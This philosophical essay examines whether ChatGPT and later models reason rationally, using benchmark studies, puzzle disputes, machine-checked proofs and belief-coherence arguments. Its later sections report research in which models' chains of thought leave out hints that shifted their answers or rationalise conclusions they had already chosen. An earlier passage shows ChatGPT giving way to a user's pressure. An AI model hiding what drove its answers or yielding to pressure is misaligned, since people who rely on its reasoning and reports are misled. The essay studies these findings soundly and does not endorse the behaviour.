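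The study's most capable version of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, solved 5% of these problems. ChatGPT solved 59% with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4, and people solved 38%. The researchers also wrote 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3 noticed the false assumption in 18% of these questions, and ChatGPT noticed it in 74% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. People missed it 64% of the time.

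People think, yet they got most of these items wrong, so failing most of them can't show that a system does not think. GPT-3 did far worse than people on the lily problems, with 5% correct compared to 38%, but both fall short of a standard of "most cases". A defender who wants to draw the line between those two scores needs a further argument for doing so.

High scores on such items call for the same caution. GPT-3's score on one type of problem rose from 2% to 92% after it saw two solved examples, because the right answer repeats a duration given in the question. Hagendorff and colleagues also allow that some models may have seen enough similar problems in training to answer from memory. Neither GPT-4's 96% nor GPT-3's 5% establishes whether the model was rational in general.

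The problem about Mable supports the defender better, because hardly any adult would get it wrong and it is not a trick question. Arkoudas expects the reply that humans make mistakes too. He answers that these errors are not the slips of a tired or careless person, and that someone who kept making them would lack basic concepts such as entailment. If that person also produced many examples of perfect reasoning, Arkoudas would suspect memorisation or cheating.

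This standard, unlike Stoljar and Zhang's, treats a few errors as proof of missing competence, however many correct inferences surround them. It is reasonable for people, whose abilities tend to go together. An adult who can't tell whether Mable was alive at noon probably can't do much logic at all. The standard is less reasonable for GPT-4, whose abilities were oddly uneven. GPT-4 offered a counterexample to modus tollens, but it also answered more than nine in ten of Holliday and colleagues' questions correctly, and half of those questions used nonsense words. That record is hard to explain if GPT-4 had no grasp of entailment and was only repeating arguments it had seen.

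In *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*, a published comment on Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Sacco (2025) doubts that abstract rationality is the right benchmark for people or for models. Mental habits that look irrational in a puzzle may have worked well in the settings where they developed. Stoljar and Zhang's definition is abstract in this way, so the doubt applies to it too and doesn't support using the puzzles as evidence that ChatGPT is irrational.

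### Why inconsistency may threaten belief more than error

Conflicting answers can't establish that most of a model's answers are wrong. When two answers to the same yes-or-no question conflict, exactly one of them is wrong, so a model that contradicted itself on every pair would still be right half the time. If 20% of the pairs conflict, it follows only that at least 10% of the answers are wrong.

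Counting wrong answers may miss the most troubling thing about inconsistency, which is that no single belief explains the answers. If ChatGPT always said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however the question was worded, a false belief would explain its answers. If it said "Sydney" to one wording and "Canberra" to another, neither belief would explain both. Even the right answer would then be little evidence of inference, since someone who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time without inferring anything.

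Inconsistency can therefore support Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion independently of their premises. Severe enough instability would suggest that ChatGPT has no beliefs to reason from, and so makes no inferences, good or bad.

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider it under two theories of belief. On interpretationism, a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour, and behaviour that shifts with small changes of wording is hard to explain as the pursuit of a stable goal. On representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Instability is a problem here too, because a state that guides answers under one wording but not another may not be playing that part.

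It is unclear how much instability is too much, since people are inconsistent as well. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that in about one in ten pairs of mathematical statements, language models judged that one statement contradicted the other but not the reverse. People who had labelled an earlier collection of sentences did worse. The sentences were different, so the comparison is loose, but those people obviously had beliefs. The problem also persisted after the models of 2023. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still describes a recurring failure of consistent judgement.

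Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies that they think are worth developing. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Two instances that disagree are then no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

This reply fits the paraphrase tests fairly well, because a different agent could be answering each wording. But the agent that took children playing in water to be fleeing from zombies still made a bad inference. The reply therefore lets us keep attributing beliefs, but it does so by treating an inconsistency as an ordinary error. It also doesn't explain contradictions within one conversation. GPT-4 reversed its answer on the modus tollens case several times in a single exchange with Arkoudas, and it contradicted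 itself within a single reply.

The second reply is that a model's outputs may differ from what it believes. A stable goal such as pleasing the user could lead it to say different things to different people. The instability would then be evidence of lying rather than of missing beliefs. This explanation is plausible where a user has made an opinion clear. It is less plausible where the verdict changes between "kids" and "children", since it is hard to see how that would please anyone. The reply also weakens the argument from errors, since a wrong answer shows a bad inference only if the model believes what it says.

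## How later models do on the same kinds of reasoning

The ChatGPT of 2023 usually began its answer straight away. When asked to multiply two large numbers, it often had to give the first digit of the product before it had written any working. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known one. Developers typically give the model many problems with checkable answers and adjust its weights to favour the chains that end correctly. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it can now try a case, reject it and start again before it answers. Whether the written steps are themselves inferences is a separate question. The answers have improved a great deal, though not evenly.

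### Logic and rewording

GPT-4 could already recognise most simple valid arguments in 2023, so later tests had to be harder. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses problems generated from a psychological theory of how people make reasoning errors. According to this theory, people hold several alternatives in mind and drop some too early when new information seems to match one. Suppose a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever. That doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever.

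The researchers used software to build 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented scenes, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral 7B, through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all new in early 2025. A few were reasoning models, which the researchers limited to 2,400 tokens of thinking.

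The study measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. More capable models tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that were fallacies the theory predicts for people. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one (p = 0.027). The study detected no correlation between capability and how often the models were right. The models averaged 40.6% correct, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%.

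Among these later studies, the result that most favors the argument from errors is an average score below half. But every problem was included because it was expected to mislead people. Richardson and colleagues also counted any answer that the premises entailed as correct. A model could therefore pass by repeating a premise, since every statement entails itself, while a model that drew a more interesting conclusion risked failing. This may partly explain why the stronger models did no better.

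Stoljar and Zhang's definition is also more lenient than this test, because it accepts a conclusion that the starting beliefs only confirm. Learning that the woman is quiet makes it more likely that she is quiet and clever, and so more likely that she is clever. A model that answers "she is clever" is wrong about what follows, but the step from the premises to that belief may still be correct under their definition. Some of the 59.4% of answers that failed the test would therefore meet the definition.

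The study also found that the order of the premises still affected the models' answers, although it makes no logical difference. Reversing their order turned 46% of the fallacies by one version of GPT-4o into correct answers, along with 50% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% of those by GPT-4.5. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but for most of the models the drop in fallacies was too large to put down to chance. The order of premises affects people's answers in a similar way.

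An anecdote from July 2026 shows that a current chatbot could still make mistakes in elementary logic. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO 2026) prints an exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about whether this argument is sound, that is, valid with true premises: there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; so there is something. ChatGPT said yes, then no, then yes again, although the user had supplied no new information. At one point it confused a premise being true with someone having shown that it is true.

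JSO grants that ChatGPT was right throughout about the argument's validity. One of the three alleged errors is also doubtful. ChatGPT translated "something exists" as "there is an x such that x = x", which is standard, and withdrew the translation when the user objected. The withdrawal looks more like giving in to the user than bad logic. A single conversation whose author was pressing for mistakes also can't show how common such lapses are.

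### Arithmetic and probability

A chain of thought helps to prevent mistakes like GPT-4's in multiplying 1405 by 1421, because the model can write out the partial products and check them. Many current systems can also run a calculator program. Results on much harder mathematics suggest that the old weakness has largely gone. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. A model that regularly got four-digit products wrong would be unlikely to do so well.

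The most useful study on probability, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separates questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 models 16 questions from the psychology of human bias, repeating each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, including how much one can infer from a small sample and whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

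One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first scenario, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second, which violates the standard theory of rational choice.

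The table covers the largest recent model in each of four families. It shows how many questions about preferences drew mostly human-like (and irrational) answers, and how many questions about beliefs drew mostly rational ones.

| Model | Preferences: mostly human-like | Beliefs: mostly rational |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
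| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

The irrationality premise is about inferences from beliefs to beliefs, so only the right-hand column bears on it directly. Someone who prefers a gamble in one scenario and not in the other may have accurate beliefs about the odds in both. The belief scores also rose between generations. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 1.5 Pro, got only two of the ten belief questions right.

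Bini and colleagues also tested something close to what Stoljar and Zhang mean by responding to evidence. They showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked for forecasts, which the models updated as new values came in. The smaller models, like people, treated movements in the series as more lasting than they were. The larger models were close to correct about how lasting the movements were. Although the study appeared in January 2026, all its models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so current systems can probably do better than these results suggest.

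### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known case against reasoning models. They tested the models on puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

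The models did well on small puzzles, but their performance collapsed as the puzzles grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a follow-up from July 2025, also reports that the models wrote fewer tokens instead of more past the point of collapse, and that ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles.

Critics replied that a model could fail the test without reasoning badly. A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, and a model may run out of room to list them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) therefore asked for a short program that would print the moves. Models including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Critics also pointed out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

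The Apple researchers then limited their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs but maintained that their main findings stood. Performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Giving the models the solution method did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or on a less familiar puzzle with checkers.

Output limits can't explain a failure on 11 moves, so the critics did not answer everything. Their own programming test was only preliminary, and the Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook exercise that a model could remember. But a puzzle score says little about how many inferences were correct, because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it finishes an 11-move puzzle with probability *p*¹¹. For *p* = 0.7 this is

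0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

A model that chose the right move 70% of the time would be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition but would still fail 98% of these puzzles. A model that chose the right move 99.9% of the time would solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, in about 36% of its attempts.

The dispute was about the models of early 2025, which *The Illusion of Thinking* suggested had "a more fundamental failure mode" in carrying out logical steps. Given what later models have done, it is hard to believe that they have the same problem.

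### Machine-checked proofs and office work

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The determinant and permanent of a large grid are both sums of a huge number of products, and they differ only in the signs. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a power of *n*. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof requires the number of operations to grow at least as fast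 as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), and OpenAI's at least as fast as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)). Both bounds grow faster than every power of *n* but slower than an exponential.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before. These are unusually direct evidence about inference because, in Stoljar and Zhang's terms, a proof that passes Lean is a long series of steps in which the starting points entail the conclusion. Memorisation, which is how Arkoudas explains perfect reasoning amid elementary errors, can't account for these proofs because there was no earlier proof to memorise.

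The selection problem applies to successes too. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts before it, and nobody knows how many wrong steps the models took. So the proofs, like a set of trick questions, can't establish what fraction of a model's inferences are correct. They do show that the models can make a series of correct inferences.

Recent models look less impressive on ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

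Some of these failures may have come from bad inferences. But most people would also fall short of a research group's hiring standard, and we don't conclude from this that they mostly reason badly.

### Why next-word predictors can't be ideally rational

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some irrationality will remain however good the models get. A language model turns probabilities into answers by either giving the most probable continuation or picking one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Goldstein assumes that the probabilities themselves are faultless and reflect how likely the model takes various claims to be, then shows that the answers can still conflict.

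Suppose Ash and Birch are two of several horses in a race, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether Ash will win, and the same for Birch. Only one horse can win, so "yes" should get 0.8 when the question is whether one of the two will win. A model that always outputs the most probable answer will answer "no" for Ash, "no" for Birch, and "yes" when asked whether one of them will win.

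The trouble gets worse when someone asks for the odds. Suppose the model spreads its confidence over three hypotheses about the chances:

| Confidence in the hypothesis | Ash wins | Birch wins | One of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model answers 30% when asked about Ash, which has more support than 10% or 20%, and 40% when asked about Birch. When asked whether either will win, it answers 30% instead of 70%, the sum of its first two answers, because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 give 30%. A sensible person would average the hypotheses and get 21% for Ash, 25% for Birch and 46% for either, which is the sum of the other two.

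A bookmaker could exploit the model's answers. Suppose each bet pays $100 if it wins. The model would pay $30 for a bet on Ash and $40 for a bet on Birch, and would sell a bet on "one of them" for $30. That leaves it $40 down before the race, and no result can change this. If Ash or Birch wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no money changes hands. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Goldstein makes a parallel argument about choices. A model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little for each swap as it went round in a circle.

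The argument depends on asking the questions separately. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% and 40% are in its context, and a capable model could then answer 70%. Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within one conversation. A reasoning model might also calculate the weighted average in its chain of thought before answering, though not necessarily every time.

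Even where the argument succeeds, it does not support the irrationality premise. A single Dutch book shows that a thinker is not ideally rational, because an ideally rational thinker would never hold conflicting beliefs, but Stoljar and Zhang's definition requires only correct inferences in most cases. Exactly one of the three yes-or-no answers about the race must be false, whichever horse wins. Each is still more likely to be true than false, and a careful person might well say "probably" in front of all three.

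Goldstein is more concerned with whether models have beliefs at all, since many theories of belief require a thinker to be coherent "by and large". The argument is stronger here. Human lapses look like noise, or like particular biases that interfere with a basic competence. But a next-word predictor's inconsistencies come from the same process as all its other answers, so they could be widespread. Researchers would have to measure how widespread they are, and Goldstein suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough for belief.

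### What remains of the argument from errors

Even the results for the 38 models that Richardson and colleagues tested do little to support the argument from errors. The models were wrong 59.4% of the time on average. If that figure replaces GPT-3.5's 71% in the earlier calculation, and we again suppose errors in 10% of other inferences, failures are a majority only if more than about 81% of a model's inferences resemble problems built to mislead people. Once a model gets more than half of even these hard problems right, no share of them would make failures a majority. A defender of the argument would then have to find a large class of ordinary inferences that models get wrong more often than the puzzles.

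The defender could require more than "most cases", for instance that a thinker never make elementary mistakes. That standard would fit the exchange about soundness, but people would fail it too, since they get the quiet-and-clever problem wrong and contradict themselves under questioning.

Stoljar and Zhang could instead restrict their argument to the ChatGPT of 2022 and 2023. The name "ChatGPT" has covered several quite different models, and GPT-3.5's record was poor enough to give the argument some support. But the conclusion would then be that ChatGPT did not think when it was released, which would leave open whether it started to after an upgrade. That conclusion isn't absurd, but it is much weaker than the claim that ChatGPT doesn't think.

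## Whether working step by step counts as responding to evidence

A correct answer does not show whether a model reached its conclusion because of its premises. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking steps that logically follow from each other. But a student can produce such steps by copying a proof from a textbook, without inferring anything.

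Suppose a user asks whether geckos have fur, and a reasoning model writes this chain of thought:

1. Every gecko is a reptile.
2. No reptile has fur.
3. So no gecko has fur.

The first two lines entail the third. If all three express beliefs about animals, and the model moves from the first two to the third, it has made a correct inference by Stoljar and Zhang's definition.

A defender of the irrationality premise could reply that each line is itself drawn from evidence about tokens. This reply is a reconstruction that the critics don't attribute to Stoljar and Zhang, but it naturally extends the argument from the kind of evidence. On this view, the model would believe that every gecko is a reptile only because "reptile" tends to appear near "gecko", so it would have inferred both premises badly before drawing a good inference from them.

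That makes two bad inferences and one good one. But a chain with two premises from memory and 20 steps derived from them would have 20 good inferences out of 22. The defender therefore has to say the same about the derived steps, namely that the model writes "So no gecko has fur" because those words are likely to come next, whatever the earlier lines mean. This claim is harder to assess by reflection alone. It helps to know whether the written premises affect the conclusion, which researchers have tested experimentally.

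### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. The model writes the chain before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this doesn't mean the chain caused the answer. Processing the question about geckos might be enough to determine the answer "no" before the model writes the syllogism.

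One way to check is to plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who used hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints shifted the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

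Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and an answer they had supposedly given before 35.5%.

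These figures depend a good deal on method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement may partly explain the difference. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those chains had been doing some work. They also sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. That is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in just 13% of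 its attempts, independently each time, its chance of at least one mention would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and the other 87% of its chains would still leave the hint out.

An unmentioned hint is weaker evidence for the irrationality premise than it may seem, though. A professor's opinion or an answer key makes an answer more probable, so a model that switches to the suggested answer may be responding correctly to its evidence and then giving a misleading account of why. People also give misleading accounts of their choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they didn't give its position as a reason. Psychologists concluded that people have limited insight into their own choices, not that they can't make inferences.

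Unfaithfulness does show that a written chain of thought is an unreliable record of a model's inferences. Anyone who credits the model with every valid step in the chain may be crediting it with inferences it never made.

It would be worse if a model chose its premises to suit its conclusion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this without planting hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers. One pair was about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, reasoning from the hemisphere each is in. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places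 on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the answers leaned strongly one way and fitted a wider bias towards "yes" or "no". Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met this standard for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They admit that rewording a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts, but they also found that models' internal activity partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test catches only rationalisation that ends in contradiction. A model could decide on an answer first and argue for it afterwards without contradicting itself.

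Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Reasoning Theater*, which examines when a model settles on its answer. They trained small programs called probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity, and compared them with a second language model that could read only the chain of thought. On questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, as the chain went on, the probes and the reader improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was working the answer out as it wrote. The contrast between the two kinds of question was less clear with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, where about half of the gap between the probes and the reader remained on the science questions. Whether geckos have fur is a recall question, so a syllogism about it may well play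 no part in how the model reaches its answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only chains of thought that had helped the model reach its answer. The model's confidence in that answer typically jumped at a single sentence, often well before the end. The researchers then altered numbers in chains that one model, gpt-oss-20b, had written for competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers leading up to the jump, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. In much of the later text, the model was rechecking its work, which had little effect.

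So on hard problems, at least, the early steps affect the later output. This is evidence against a defender who says that the written premises have no effect. It doesn't show that the model infers from them, because a purely associative process would also give different outputs for different inputs.

### What else inference might require

A 2026 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, contrasts two approaches to this problem. Researchers studying faithfulness have mostly treated reasoning as a pattern of inputs and outputs. Philosophers have tended to ask about the internal connection between evidence and conclusion, in which a thinker draws the conclusion because of how they construe the evidence. The speaker warns that the philosophical tradition can overintellectualise inference, but argues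 that engineers have practical reasons to take its richer notion seriously.

On a behavioural approach, the question is nearly settled. *Language and Thought* (2025) requires a system to regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the domains people reason about, without relying on mere memorisation, and argues that models such as GPT-4 do this.

Philosophical accounts differ in how much they add to this, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three. Paul Boghossian requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require a rule, built into the mind, that works on the form of thoughts, so the step about geckos would work the same way for newts or teapots. Cameron Buckner requires less. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack, and on his account a lioness infers when she judges that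 the giraffe in front of her is stuck in this way.

Holliday and colleagues reported that GPT-4 succeeded with nonsense words, which is some evidence that it is sensitive to form. But Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers don't use variables in the way such rules seem to require. Boghossian's condition is the hardest to test, because a model that writes "therefore" may not be taking one claim to support another.

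### Are language models only associating?

Gottlieb and colleagues think that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate one thing with another. Hearing "salt" may make someone think of pepper, but it gives them no reason to believe anything about pepper. Such a transition is arational, meaning it is neither rational nor irrational.

Their test for whether a transition is associative is to ask what can change it. Suppose a plate of lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, once made you sick. Learning that someone had poisoned it gives you a good reason not to blame the fish, but the smell may still turn your stomach. Extinction does weaken an association, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. So does counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value, as when a shock collar stops a dog from leaving the yard. If these methods can directly change a transition and reasons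 can't, the transition is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider the ways of changing a language model. They classify further pretraining as extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough ordinary text. They classify fine-tuning on people's ratings as counterconditioning, since low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, doesn't target any particular transition.

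Chatting is the hard case, because it looks like giving the model reasons. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning, and not much like associative learning. They still deny that it is a response to reasons. Their main argument is roughly this:

1. A consideration rationally changes a thinker's mind only if it becomes the thinker's own reason.
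2. It can become the thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it.
3. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
4. Chatting does not change the weights.
5. So nothing that a user types can rationally change a model's mind.

"Baltimore is not in Texas" is a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, but on this argument it can't be the model's reason. The argument would also apply to any new result a model works out in its chain of thought, such as a partial product, because writing it down doesn't change the weights.

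The weak point is line 3. Goldstein and Levinstein offer a reply to it while discussing the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs when it meets strong counter-evidence. They distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a language model, the weights would store the dispositional beliefs. The occurrent ones would be in the activations, the temporary internal activity that a prompt sets off, which changes during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. Like that reasoner, GPT-2 learned quickly from the examples in a prompt and improved as it got more of them. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude only that a model could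 have occurrent beliefs that respond to evidence even if it had no dispositional beliefs.

Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in support of line 3. But that paper draws the same distinction, placing dispositional attitudes in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. Gottlieb and colleagues also count occurrent judgements as thoughts, so they need to explain why such a judgement couldn't change a model's mind. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument during a conversation, even though they may forget the conversation soon after it ends.

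Stoljar and Zhang could reply that chatting with the model only works around a transition without changing it, since the model may make the same mistake in the next conversation. But people often respond to reasons in this way. Someone who sees a wet lawn infers that it rained, then drops the idea on hearing that the sprinkler was on. That person has responded to evidence, even though the next wet lawn will prompt the same inference.

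Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that a chat could work rationally by directing the model's attention. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they hold that attention can be assessed as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Applying this test requires already knowing whether the model infers, so the test remains undecided. This is a weaker result than showing that models only associate.

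A fairer test would be whether models respond to good reasons and resist bad ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. ChatGPT seemed to yield to pressure when it withdrew its translation in the exchange with JSO. But in Young's experiment, where every hint pointed to a wrong answer, models switched to that answer in only 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model.

### Irrational or arational

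The premise that ChatGPT is not rational could mean that it makes inferences but gets most of them wrong (it is irrational) or that it makes no inferences at all (it is arational).

If the premise means that ChatGPT would be irrational, every correct inference counts against the premise, so the benchmark gains matter. If it means that ChatGPT would be arational, errors don't support it and a high score doesn't refute it, because a model might get the right answers by association. The relevant evidence is whether premises and corrections change a model's conclusions in the way that reasons would.

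Stoljar and Zhang's phrase, that ChatGPT "does not respond correctly to its evidence", could mean that it responds incorrectly or that it doesn't respond to evidence at all. The charge of use-mention confusion fits only the first reading, because a mind that merely thought of France on reading the word "Paris" would not have drawn any conclusion.

On the irrational reading, Gottlieb and colleagues' objection that bad inference is still thinking challenges the premise that thinking requires rationality. Even if the objection succeeded, it would not refute the premise that ChatGPT is irrational.

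On the arational reading, critics must object instead that association is itself a kind of thinking. When "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, people naturally say that the word made them think of lawyers. Stoljar and Zhang would then have to argue that a thinker must make inferences, not just that its inferences must mostly be good. They would also have to answer Buckner, who treats inference as a refined form of association. If he is right, showing that a model is associative would not be enough to show that it is arational.
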